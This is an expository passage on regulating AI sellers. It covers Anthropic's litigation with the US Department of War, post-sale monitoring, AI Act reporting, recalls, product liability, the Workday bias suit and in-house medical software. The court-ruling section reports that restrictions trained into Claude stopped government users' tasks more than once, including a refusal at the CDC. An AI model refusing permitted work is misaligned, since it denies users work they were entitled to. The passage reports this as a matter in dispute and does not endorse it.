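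Even a valid rule might achieve little. If the detective in the Osorio case ignored his own department's policy, a signature on the seller's form would not have stopped him. For the rule to work, the seller would have to find out which police forces had broken their promises and cut them off, as a drug maker can with a careless doctor. Many sellers would hesitate, because a police force is a bigger customer than a doctor and can switch to another seller.

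### When the buyer is stronger than the seller

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used its usage policy to limit what the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) could do with Claude, though no law required it to. In 2026 the company refused to remove the last two limits.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the federal trial court's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had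 no technical means of enforcing the policy.

In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

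The department held that the law should set the limits on military operations and that a private company should have no veto over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic had suggested officials call the company for permission if they needed an exception in real time, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the trial court found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

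On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on March 3.

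Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the trial court in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair procedure. She also concluded that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government no longer relied on its earlier claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. Lin pointed out that on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had written "we are very close here" in an email about the contract. She stressed that the department could choose another AI supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic.

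Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the decision to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use, and the majority held that this did not require a hostile motive. It reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the argument over the operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin had examined one of these refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

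The different wording explains part of the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about why the department acted. In the passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority relies on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and acted against it only when the negotiations broke down. This is a strong argument about the decision to stop buying Claude, but it does less to justify forbidding every military contractor to deal with Anthropic, even on unrelated work, which was among the measures that Lin found unlawful.

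Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the statute for deliberate subversion carried out by deception. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, highlights her warning that the majority's reading covers any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable. The worry is justified, though the department would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The statute gives the same power to the heads of other agencies, so an agency such as the FBI could try to use it against a face-matching company that insisted on a "lead only" clause. State police forces don't have this power, but they can buy from a competitor.

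The dispute was still open in late 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, weighing the military's needs during a conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

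Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the dispute could not take this form in Europe. But the AI Act would have given Anthropic little help, because the Act has a military exclusion.

The department's position depended on having rival suppliers. At the February meeting Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. Hours after the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the department. Amodei told his staff in a memo that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers remained available as suppliers.

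A limit that one seller adopts voluntarily can be a useful signal, and Anthropic's made the two disputed uses a public issue. But it could not keep AI out of those uses, because the department could get a model elsewhere. A legal duty on all sellers would have removed that option, at least among companies within the lawmaker's reach, and a company that refused the department would have been obeying the law rather than choosing to defy its customer. Congress could also act more directly by outlawing either use, since no division of powers protects a federal department from Congress. The department asked for "all lawful uses", so the clause would then no longer cover the outlawed use, whichever company supplied the model.

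## Monitoring, withdrawal and liability after sale

If a police force breaks its promise to treat face matches only as leads, the seller's ability to find out and respond depends largely on whose computers run the software.

### Hosted and installed software

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis alarm that runs on the seller's servers. The hospital sends in each patient's readings, and the ward gets back a score from the model. The seller can record these exchanges, so it could notice if the hospital were using an adult alarm on children. It can also fix a fault for every customer overnight, block one feature, or close the hospital's account.

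If the hospital installs the same program on its own computers, the readings never have to leave the building, and the seller knows only what the hospital tells it. The seller can write a fix, but the hospital's IT staff decide when to install it. If the seller wants to withdraw the program, it can do little more than ask the hospital to stop using it, unless the program needs a licence key that expires.

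Many products run on the customer's computers but fetch updates from the seller. This gives the seller nearly as much control as hosting does, and it exposes customers to the seller's mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals had to postpone operations.

| | Hosted by the seller | Installed, with automatic updates | Installed, with no connection |
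|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller can see | Inputs, outputs and account activity, if privacy law and the contract allow it | Whatever the program sends back | What the customer chooses to share |
| What it can change | The whole product, at once | The program, unless the customer blocks updates | Nothing, until the customer installs a new version |
| How it can stop the use | Close the account | Send an update that disables the program | Ask the customer, or let a licence key expire |

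Even a seller that hosts its own system sees only part of what happens when customers use it. The seller of a sepsis alarm knows the score a patient received, but not whether a nurse came or whether the patient had sepsis. A face-matching company knows which photograph a police officer searched with, but not whether the officer arrested anyone.

The contract may also prevent the seller from looking at the customer's data. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it would not look at the customer's content, so it checked its own business records, including how much storage Israel's defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. In September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. By then, according to The Guardian, the unit had moved the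 recordings out of the Dutch data centre.

### What sellers must find out and report

Under the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, sellers of high-risk systems must keep collecting and analysing data on each system's performance after sale and throughout its lifetime, following a plan they have written in advance (European Commission, *Article 72*). The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, so this article doesn't oblige deployers to send any. The article also exempts police forces' sensitive operational data. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish a template for the plan, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

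Serious incidents have their own procedure, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. They include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a recruiter notices that the company's hiring software never shortlists women, for example, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The employer immediately tells the seller, and then the regulator. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.
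2. The seller reports to the regulator once it has found a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the software and the harm. It has at most 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. It has only two if the breach harms people in several member states.
3. The seller investigates and corrects the fault. Until it has told the regulator, it may not alter the software in ways that could hide the cause.
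4. The regulator acts within seven days of receiving the report.

All of this starts only when an employer notices a pattern and tells a regulator that the company may have been discriminating. Many employers will be slow to notice.

The draft guidance narrows the reporting duty further by excluding harm from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users, and by counting breaches of fundamental rights only if they are significant and on a large scale. The arrest of one innocent man after a false face match would probably not count. The Commission understandably doesn't want a report of every minor user error, but a regulator would particularly want to hear about misuse that the seller failed to foresee, since the seller's tests and instructions could not have dealt with it.

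Sellers of medical devices report only fundamental rights breaches under the AI Act, because the EU's device rules already require them to report deaths and serious injuries. For hospitals, those rules only require member states to encourage reporting. *Article 26* of the AI Act will partly close this gap by requiring hospitals to tell the seller about any serious incident they identify, but not before August 2028.

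### When users do not report

Experience with ordinary medical devices suggests that users report very few problems unless the law requires it. In 1986 the US Congress's audit office found that the FDA heard about less than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices still have no such duty.

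Since December 2019, Canadian federal regulations have required hospitals to report serious medical device incidents to Health Canada within 30 days of documenting them, even though hospitals are mostly a provincial matter. This reporting duty is easier to defend as part of keeping dangerous products off the market than a rule about staffing would be. But it doesn't cover private clinics, most nursing homes, or a doctor who asks a general chatbot for advice.

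Reports of problems with AI medical devices are still scarce in the United States, where both hospitals and manufacturers have reporting duties. In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's database for reports on more than 800 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found fewer than 1,000, nearly all about a handful of products. Some of the other products may have few or no reports because they work well. In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI devices and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in about a quarter of them. Another third contained too little information to tell.

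AI failures are also harder to notice than a broken pump. When a sepsis alarm fails to go off, staff see a patient get sicker, which happens with sepsis anyway. Incident reports would not have revealed how many cases Epic's first sepsis model missed at Michigan.

A lawmaker that cannot order hospitals to report could make reporting a condition of supply, as the FDA does for some dangerous drugs. The seller would then have to collect outcome data from its customers, or at least a sample of them, and cut off those who refused. This would work better for outcomes that hospitals already record, such as deaths and transfers to intensive care, than for mistakes that somebody has to admit.

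### Recalls and closed accounts

Customers rarely return recalled software. Under the AI Act, a recall can mean disabling the system. A seller that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and tell its customers, and regulators can also order a recall. In the United States, companies usually recall software by sending out a corrected version.

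Recalls of AI devices are fairly common and often come early. Branden Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled, 182 times in total, and that about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall helps patients only if hospitals act on it, which is much less certain for an installed program than for a hosted one.

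Sometimes the hospital is better placed than the seller or the regulator to turn off a model. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its Epic sepsis model because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts. The hospital noticed the problem on its own wards, and its decision didn't depend on Epic or the FDA.

Switching a system off can also hurt patients, because staff come to depend on it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed too, but it suggests that a hospital that loses its AI may do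 worse than one that never had it.

This makes closing an account a poor penalty for one careless ward. If a welfare office lost its payment system because an official misused it, most of the harm would fall on claimants. A seller that hosts the software can respond more mildly, such as by blocking one user or one function. A lawmaker could also require sellers to give notice of a suspension and leave a basic version running, except when the software itself is causing the harm. But a customer has less reason to keep its promises if it knows the seller won't cut it off. The FDA faced a similar dilemma over clozapine.

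### Making the seller pay

Lawmakers can also let injured people sue the seller. If a company has to pay when customers misuse its product in foreseeable ways, it has a financial reason to screen its customers and build in safeguards, and lawmakers don't have to specify which safeguards.

Suppose a seller earns $50,000 a year from a hospital with too few night staff. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the hospital will overlook an alarm and a patient will die, and a court would award $5 million. The expected cost is $100,000 a year, so the seller would refuse the customer. If a louder second alarm costs $10,000 a year and cuts the risk to 0.5 per cent, the sale becomes profitable again. But if only one family in ten manages to win its case, the seller does best by selling the product without the safeguard:

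| Yearly profit from the hospital | Every family wins | One family in ten wins |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sell | $0 | $0 |
| Sell without the second alarm | −$50,000 | $40,000 |
| Sell with the second alarm | $15,000 | $37,500 |

The rules of proof therefore matter as much as the liability itself. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), eases them for products that sellers put on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the seller was careless.

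It is difficult for a patient to prove that a machine-learning model is defective, so the directive helps claimants. If they have a plausible case, the court can order the seller to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the seller withholds that evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Once the AI Act's testing duties apply, a breach of them could therefore help a patient win. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. The seller can rebut these presumptions.

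The user's choices give the seller only a limited defence. If a defective alarm misses a patient's sepsis and a nurse also skips a check, the seller owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital. If the alarm worked and the nurse ignored it, the product may not be defective. But courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, so the patient could argue that frequent false alarms foreseeably led staff to stop responding. The seller may owe less if the patient was partly at fault.

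The directive also keeps a seller responsible for as long as it can update the software. A seller that could have sent a necessary safety update but didn't cannot escape liability by showing that the product was safe when sold. A seller has a better defence if its program runs on a disconnected computer. A hospital that writes its own software can count as a manufacturer too, but only if it uses the software in the course of a commercial activity, a condition that may exclude many public hospitals.

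The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongful arrest or a lost job by itself. The Commission proposed a companion law to help people prove other claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, while five countries had made no known progress.

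The power to create liability is divided too. In Canada, tort law is mainly provincial, but in *General Motors* the Supreme Court upheld a right to sue that Parliament had included in its competition act, because the right was part of a valid federal scheme. Parliament could probably attach a similar right to a valid act on AI sellers. In the United States, injury claims mostly come under state law, which Congress can override.

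### Workday and its customers' decisions

The most important test of a seller's liability for its customers' choices is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after more than a hundred employers that used the software rejected him. American law forbids discrimination by employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that if employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting candidates, they and Workday should not both escape responsibility.

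The case depends mainly on disparate impact, meaning that a practice looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought common evidence could settle whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the applicants' shared injury was losing the chance "to compete on equal footing". Workday said in its filings that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period.

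In June 2026 Lin also allowed applicants nationwide to bring claims under California's employment discrimination act, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). California could thus use an employer's supplier to influence hiring in Texas that it cannot regulate directly. If an appeal court agrees, the home states of AI companies would have considerable power over deployers elsewhere. However, Texas may object to California deciding how Texan employers hire Texan applicants.

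The plaintiffs asked for class status in September. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions in dispute. It says that each customer chooses which features to switch on, recruiters decide whom to reject, and there is no evidence the software scored most of the people in the collective. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

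Workday's strongest point is that the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages, and that their expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. Workday also points out that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is less persuasive than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no answer. A useful test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at each group of employers. That requires ages, and a seller that never records them is harder to sue. A law that made sellers test for age bias would give future plaintiffs like Mobley better evidence.

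### Shields and empty pockets

Mexico has tried to use American courts against sellers whose customers it cannot control. The country has a single gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, but traffickers bring in large numbers of guns bought in the United States. Mexico has no authority over American gun dealers, so in 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers. It argued that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, refused to impose controls on those dealers and designed some guns to appeal to cartels.

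In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. A 2005 statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products. The exception is when a maker knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and this caused the harm, so Mexico had to claim that the makers had aided the dealers' crimes. Justice Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, because doing too little to stop other people's crimes is different from taking part in them, and the makers sold to distributors, not directly to dealers. The Court did not decide whether the path from factory to cartel was too long to count as causation, which could have defeated Mexico's suit even without the statute.

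Under a similar shield for AI, a seller that ignored obvious misuse would usually owe nothing, so liability would give it little reason to screen its customers. Congress has passed no such general shield. A 2025 Senate bill, the RISE Act, would have protected developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers used their products, if the developers published certain information about them. Narrower protections already exist. Patients generally can't bring state claims over the design of a medical device that has passed the FDA's strictest review, but most AI devices reached the market by an easier route that usually gives no such protection. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it probably doesn't protect a company whose chatbot wrote the harmful text.

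A seller also has to be able to pay. A start-up with $1 million can lose no more than that, so a potential $50 million judgment gives it no more reason to be careful than a $1 million one. Babylon, a British company known for its symptom-checking chatbot, was valued at about $4 billion when it listed in New York in 2021 and collapsed less than two years later. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to compensate victims of insolvent sellers through special schemes, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to do so. Compulsory insurance would help more, because an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to ask how customers use the product.

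## Systems built in-house, general-purpose models and open weights

Seller duties only work if there is a seller, and a hospital can often do without one. It can write its own sepsis alarm, use a general chatbot for a medical task that the chatbot's seller never mentioned, or download a model and run it on its own computers. Laws that are triggered by a sale can miss all of these, but how much they miss varies a lot between legal systems.

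### What counts as "sold" in Canada

In 2022, Da Silva and colleagues described a gap in the regulation of tools that hospitals build for their own patients, and it was still open in 2026. Canada's device regulations, last amended in June 2026, cover only sales, advertising and imports. They define a manufacturer as a person who sells a device under their own name and is responsible for designing, making or modifying it. A hospital that writes an alarm for its own use is therefore not legally a manufacturer.

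The import trigger leads to odd results. The federal rules apply if a Winnipeg hospital imports an alarm from a Minnesota hospital to use on its patients, but not if its own programmers write the same alarm.

It is unclear what counts as a sale even when software changes hands. Health Canada's guidance says that a sale generally requires a transfer of ownership. The draft included downloads from an online store, according to Torys' *Consultation now open on draft guidance on Software as Medical Device regulation* (2019). Da Silva and colleagues consider the guidance narrower than the Food and Drugs Act, which also covers leasing. They suggest that the regulatory gap may even extend to a group of hospitals that develops a tool together without commercialising it. That reading seems strongest for hospitals under one management, since the Act treats even free distribution as selling.

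The regulations do apply to formal clinical trials, so a hospital may need federal permission to run a proper trial of its own alarm, but it needs none to switch the alarm on without a trial. This is backwards, because the requirement falls on hospitals that are trying to find out whether their alarms work.

Da Silva and colleagues found that software that keeps learning after its release was nearly impossible to license in 2022, because a company must show that its software performs as intended and this kind of software keeps changing after it is tested. A hospital could still build such software for itself. In 2025 Health Canada began accepting plans that describe a product's future changes, which helps sellers, but hospitals that build their own tools still need no plan.

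Parliament could close some of this gap. It has gone beyond regulating sales once, in a 2019 amendment that lets the health minister create special routes for novel products and covers their use. It could probably also use its criminal law power to forbid hospitals to rely on untested alarms. A federal licence for hospitals' software teams would be much riskier, because the Supreme Court struck down most of the licensing system for fertility clinics. The 2022 AI bill would not have helped, because it applied only to trade across borders.

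### Europe's exemption for hospitals

The European Union's device rules cover devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, but Article 5(5) of the Medical Devices Regulation then exempts those devices from most requirements. The exemption comes with conditions, which the Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives of the member states, explains in MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023). The hospital must:

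- keep the device within its own legal entity, and not make it on an industrial scale;
- meet the relevant safety and performance requirements that apply to commercial devices, and keep the evidence;
- work under an appropriate quality management system;
- show that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs, or meets them well enough;
- publish a declaration about the device, review experience with it, and correct faults.

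No independent body checks any of this before doctors start using the device, but regulators can ask for the documents, and a member state can restrict particular types of device.

The guidance gives software that staff use on site as an example of an in-house device. Hospitals with the same organiser can count as one legal entity, even if they are in different towns. An app that patients use at home does not qualify. Neither does a device that a hospital makes purely to save or earn money, so a hospital can't write its own sepsis alarm just because Epic's is expensive.

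Outside medicine, organisations gain little under the AI Act by building their own systems, because its definition of a seller includes anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes the organisation's own first use of it. From December 2027, an employer that writes its own high-risk CV screener or a police force that builds its own face-matching tool will owe the seller's duties as well as the deployer's.

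Medical devices are different because the Act treats an AI device as high-risk only if an independent body must assess it before use. In-house devices need no such assessment, so they do not meet that test, as MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) confirms. The law firm King & Spalding notes that other obligations still apply. For example, the Act's bans and transparency duties do not depend on a device's class. But a hospital that builds its own device escapes the high-risk duties of a deployer as well as those of a seller. From August 2028, the Act will require a hospital to assign trained people to oversee a newly marketed sepsis alarm that it buys, but not one that it wrote itself. It's hard to see why, since the hospital's own alarm has probably had less outside scrutiny.

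Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is high-risk under Annex III, whether or not it needs an independent assessment. If the hospital's programmers wrote both a triage program and a sepsis alarm, the Act would impose all of a seller's duties on the hospital for the triage program and almost nothing for the alarm.

The exemption may soon broaden. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that the revision would drop the ban on supplying other institutions and the condition that no equivalent device exists. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, hospitals could transfer devices to other institutions if this served public health. BioMed Alliance (2026), which speaks for medical societies, wants less paperwork and easier sharing. MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers'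 trade body, also supports simpler rules for hospitals but wants to protect the CE mark, which shows that a commercial device meets EU requirements. The European Parliament was due to vote on the proposal in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

Sharing helps small hospitals, which can't afford software teams. But a hospital that supplied its alarm to fifty others would in effect be a seller. Unless the final text said otherwise, no independent body would need to check the alarm, and the AI Act would not treat it as high-risk.

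### American laboratory tests

In the United States, the main dispute over in-house devices has concerned laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs itself. The FDA long maintained that these tests were medical devices, but it mostly chose not to enforce the device rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in enforcement over four years. It estimated that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests at nearly 1,200 laboratories and cost between $12.6 billion and $79 billion over two decades.

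Federal judge Sean Jordan struck the rule down in March 2025. He held that words in the statute such as "instrument" and "machine" refer to physical objects, while a laboratory's test is a professional service (Papagiannopoulos, *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*). He reasoned that a radiologist depends on a device to read an X-ray, but the reading itself is a service. Congress had also passed a separate law on laboratory quality in 1988, which would have had little point if the FDA already had authority over laboratories' tests. The FDA did not appeal, and in September it restored the old text, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025).

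The 1988 law covers how well laboratories perform their tests, but not clinical validity, which is how accurately a test identifies or predicts a patient's condition. No federal rule now covers clinical validity for most in-house tests. Epic's first sepsis model had this kind of weakness. It calculated its scores as designed, but they did not predict sepsis well.

Papagiannopoulos thinks the ruling could matter for AI, and a hospital could argue that an alarm its own staff wrote is part of its medical service. The argument that devices must be physical is weaker for software, because in 2016 Congress removed certain kinds of software from the definition of a device, which would have been pointless if software could never be one. Jordan also defined the tests as work that trained professionals do within a single laboratory, and did not discuss tests developed by more than one organisation.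 An alarm that a hospital built on another company's model might not fit his definition.

Congress could settle the matter with an ordinary statute, because its commerce power covers a private hospital's own software. It has repeatedly failed to pass two bills that would have done so for laboratory tests. One would have created a new review route for the tests, and the other would have left them to the 1988 law.

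Australia has gone further than the others on laboratory tests. Its device regulator requires laboratories that make their own tests to meet quality standards and to notify it of most tests. Australia's definition of supply also includes using a product to treat a patient, so a hospital company that uses its own sepsis alarm probably has duties under the Therapeutic Goods Act.

### Do strict rules make hospitals build their own?

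A company that has to test, document and insure its software will charge more for it, so strict seller rules could lead some customers to build their own. If many did, the rules would move patients from checked to unchecked software.

American laboratories provide some evidence of this. When the FDA first left in-house tests alone, in the 1970s, most were simple tests that hospitals ran in small numbers. Large laboratories later used this exemption, which was meant for hospitals, to build a business selling complex tests nationwide from central facilities. Some offered tests as laboratory-developed even though they had not designed, made and used them within one laboratory.

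However, 93.9 per cent of tests ordered in 2021 still had FDA authorisation, according to research by ARUP Laboratories and the University of Utah, as reported by the law firm Knobbe Martens. ARUP opposed the FDA's rule, so it had a reason to make in-house tests look rare. But if the figure is roughly right, decades of lighter rules for in-house tests did not lead most doctors to abandon commercial ones. Laboratories seem to have built their own mainly when no suitable commercial test existed.

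After the ruling, the American Hospital Association told MedTech Dive that applying the device rules to in-house tests would probably make many small hospital laboratories stop offering those tests. The association is not neutral, since it represents the hospitals concerned, but small laboratories can hardly afford the paperwork required of a device company.

The evidence from hospital software is similar. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that about half of those with predictive models used some they had built themselves, while about four fifths used models from the company that supplied their records system. Strict seller rules can't explain much of that building, because the FDA had left many commercial models alone, including Epic's first sepsis model. Hospitals have other good reasons to build, such as getting a model that fits their own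 patients.

Strict rules can also push hospitals to build their own systems by driving products off the market. In its proposal, the Commission acknowledges that a shortage of assessment capacity and manufacturers' lack of preparation threatened the supply of critical devices, and the Union postponed its deadlines as a result. If a company withdraws its alarm, a European hospital can more easily show that no equivalent exists.

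Nobody seems to have measured how hospitals' software choices change when seller rules tighten. Europe will offer a good test after August 2028, when the AI Act will add duties for a hospital that buys a newly marketed alarm but almost none for one that writes its own. The in-house alarm will still have to meet the conditions of the medical device rules, which may deter many hospitals from building one. Coding assistants are also making software cheaper to build, so old evidence may understate how far seller rules push hospitals to write their own. A small hospital can now get a working program without a software team, but it will still lack anyone who can test it properly.

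### A chatbot with a medical job

Suppose an emergency department buys ordinary business access to a general model, writes a page of instructions telling it to sort waiting patients by urgency, and connects it to the registration desk. The seller has not advertised a medical product, and its terms may forbid this use. In Canada and the United States, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what the seller intends, so the seller has not supplied one. The hospital has not sold anything.

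A regulator could argue that the seller surely knows how hospitals use its product and therefore intends that use. The FDA can infer a company's intentions from more than its label. But since 2021 its rules have said that knowing about doctors' unapproved use of a lawful device does not alone show that the maker intends that use. The rule concerns devices already on the market, but a chatbot company could make a similar argument about its own product.

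Some software falls outside the device rules even when its seller openly declares a medical purpose. Canadian guidance and the American statute have similar conditions for this:

| Condition | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The software does not process medical images or signals | Much the same |
| Function | It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Much the same |
| User | It only supports a health professional's decision | Much the same |
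| Human judgment | It is not meant to replace clinical judgment | The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software |

A chatbot that reads a nurse's typed notes could plausibly meet the first two conditions. The American version of the last condition is the hardest to satisfy. A chatbot can always generate reasons for its answer, but these may not reflect how it reached the answer, and a nurse with forty people waiting won't have time to examine them. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. In January 2026 the agency relaxed other parts of the guidance, including its treatment of software that gives a doctor a single recommendation.

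Da Silva and colleagues warn that Canada's exclusion for supporting software could cover almost all health-related AI if officials read it generously. The exclusion also does not account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Health Canada separately excludes administrative software, such as scheduling tools. A seller could perhaps call a triage tool a scheduling tool, since it determines who sees the doctor first. According to the Canadian Science Policy Centre editorial, tools for running the health service may get a weaker evaluation than medical products, although their benefits and risks are probably larger.

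Doctors also use chatbots without their hospital's involvement. In 2024 Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British general practitioners (GPs) and found that 20 per cent had used generative AI in their clinical work. Of those, 28 per cent had used it to suggest possible diagnoses. A repeat survey a year later found that about a quarter of the doctors had used it. The researchers recruited doctors through a website for the profession, so the exact figures may not hold for all GPs, but the practice is clearly no longer rare.

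According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, European device law generally does not regulate how an individual professional uses a device, although national rules may. But if a hospital gives a product a new medical purpose, the in-house conditions apply. The group's examples are devices with a CE mark and products sold only for research, but the reasoning seems to fit a general chatbot too. A hospital that adopted one as its sepsis alarm would need the quality system, the evidence and the public declaration, while a doctor who typed a patient's readings into a chatbot on a phone would not. If the hospital put the chatbot on its website for patients at home, it could not use the in-house exemption.

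### Who becomes the seller when the purpose changes

Under the current text of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose and thereby makes it high-risk becomes its provider, the Act's word for the seller. The Article expressly includes general-purpose systems. From December 2027, the emergency department with the chatbot would have to manage risks, write technical documentation, test the system and assess its conformity, as if it had built the triage software itself.

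The original seller then stops being the provider of that particular system. Since the July 2026 amendments, it must give the new provider:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failures;
- targeted access for testing.

None of this applies if the seller has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A seller could easily add that to its terms of use. The hospital would then be responsible for a product it can't inspect, and would have no right to help from the seller, the only company able to inspect it.

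The hospital may still be able to get the seller's help under another part of the Article, which requires anyone who supplies a model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and access it will give. The text doesn't explain how this requirement fits with the seller's right to opt out. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain in mid-2026. In any case, a seller that dislikes the hospital's plan can refuse to sign and close the account.

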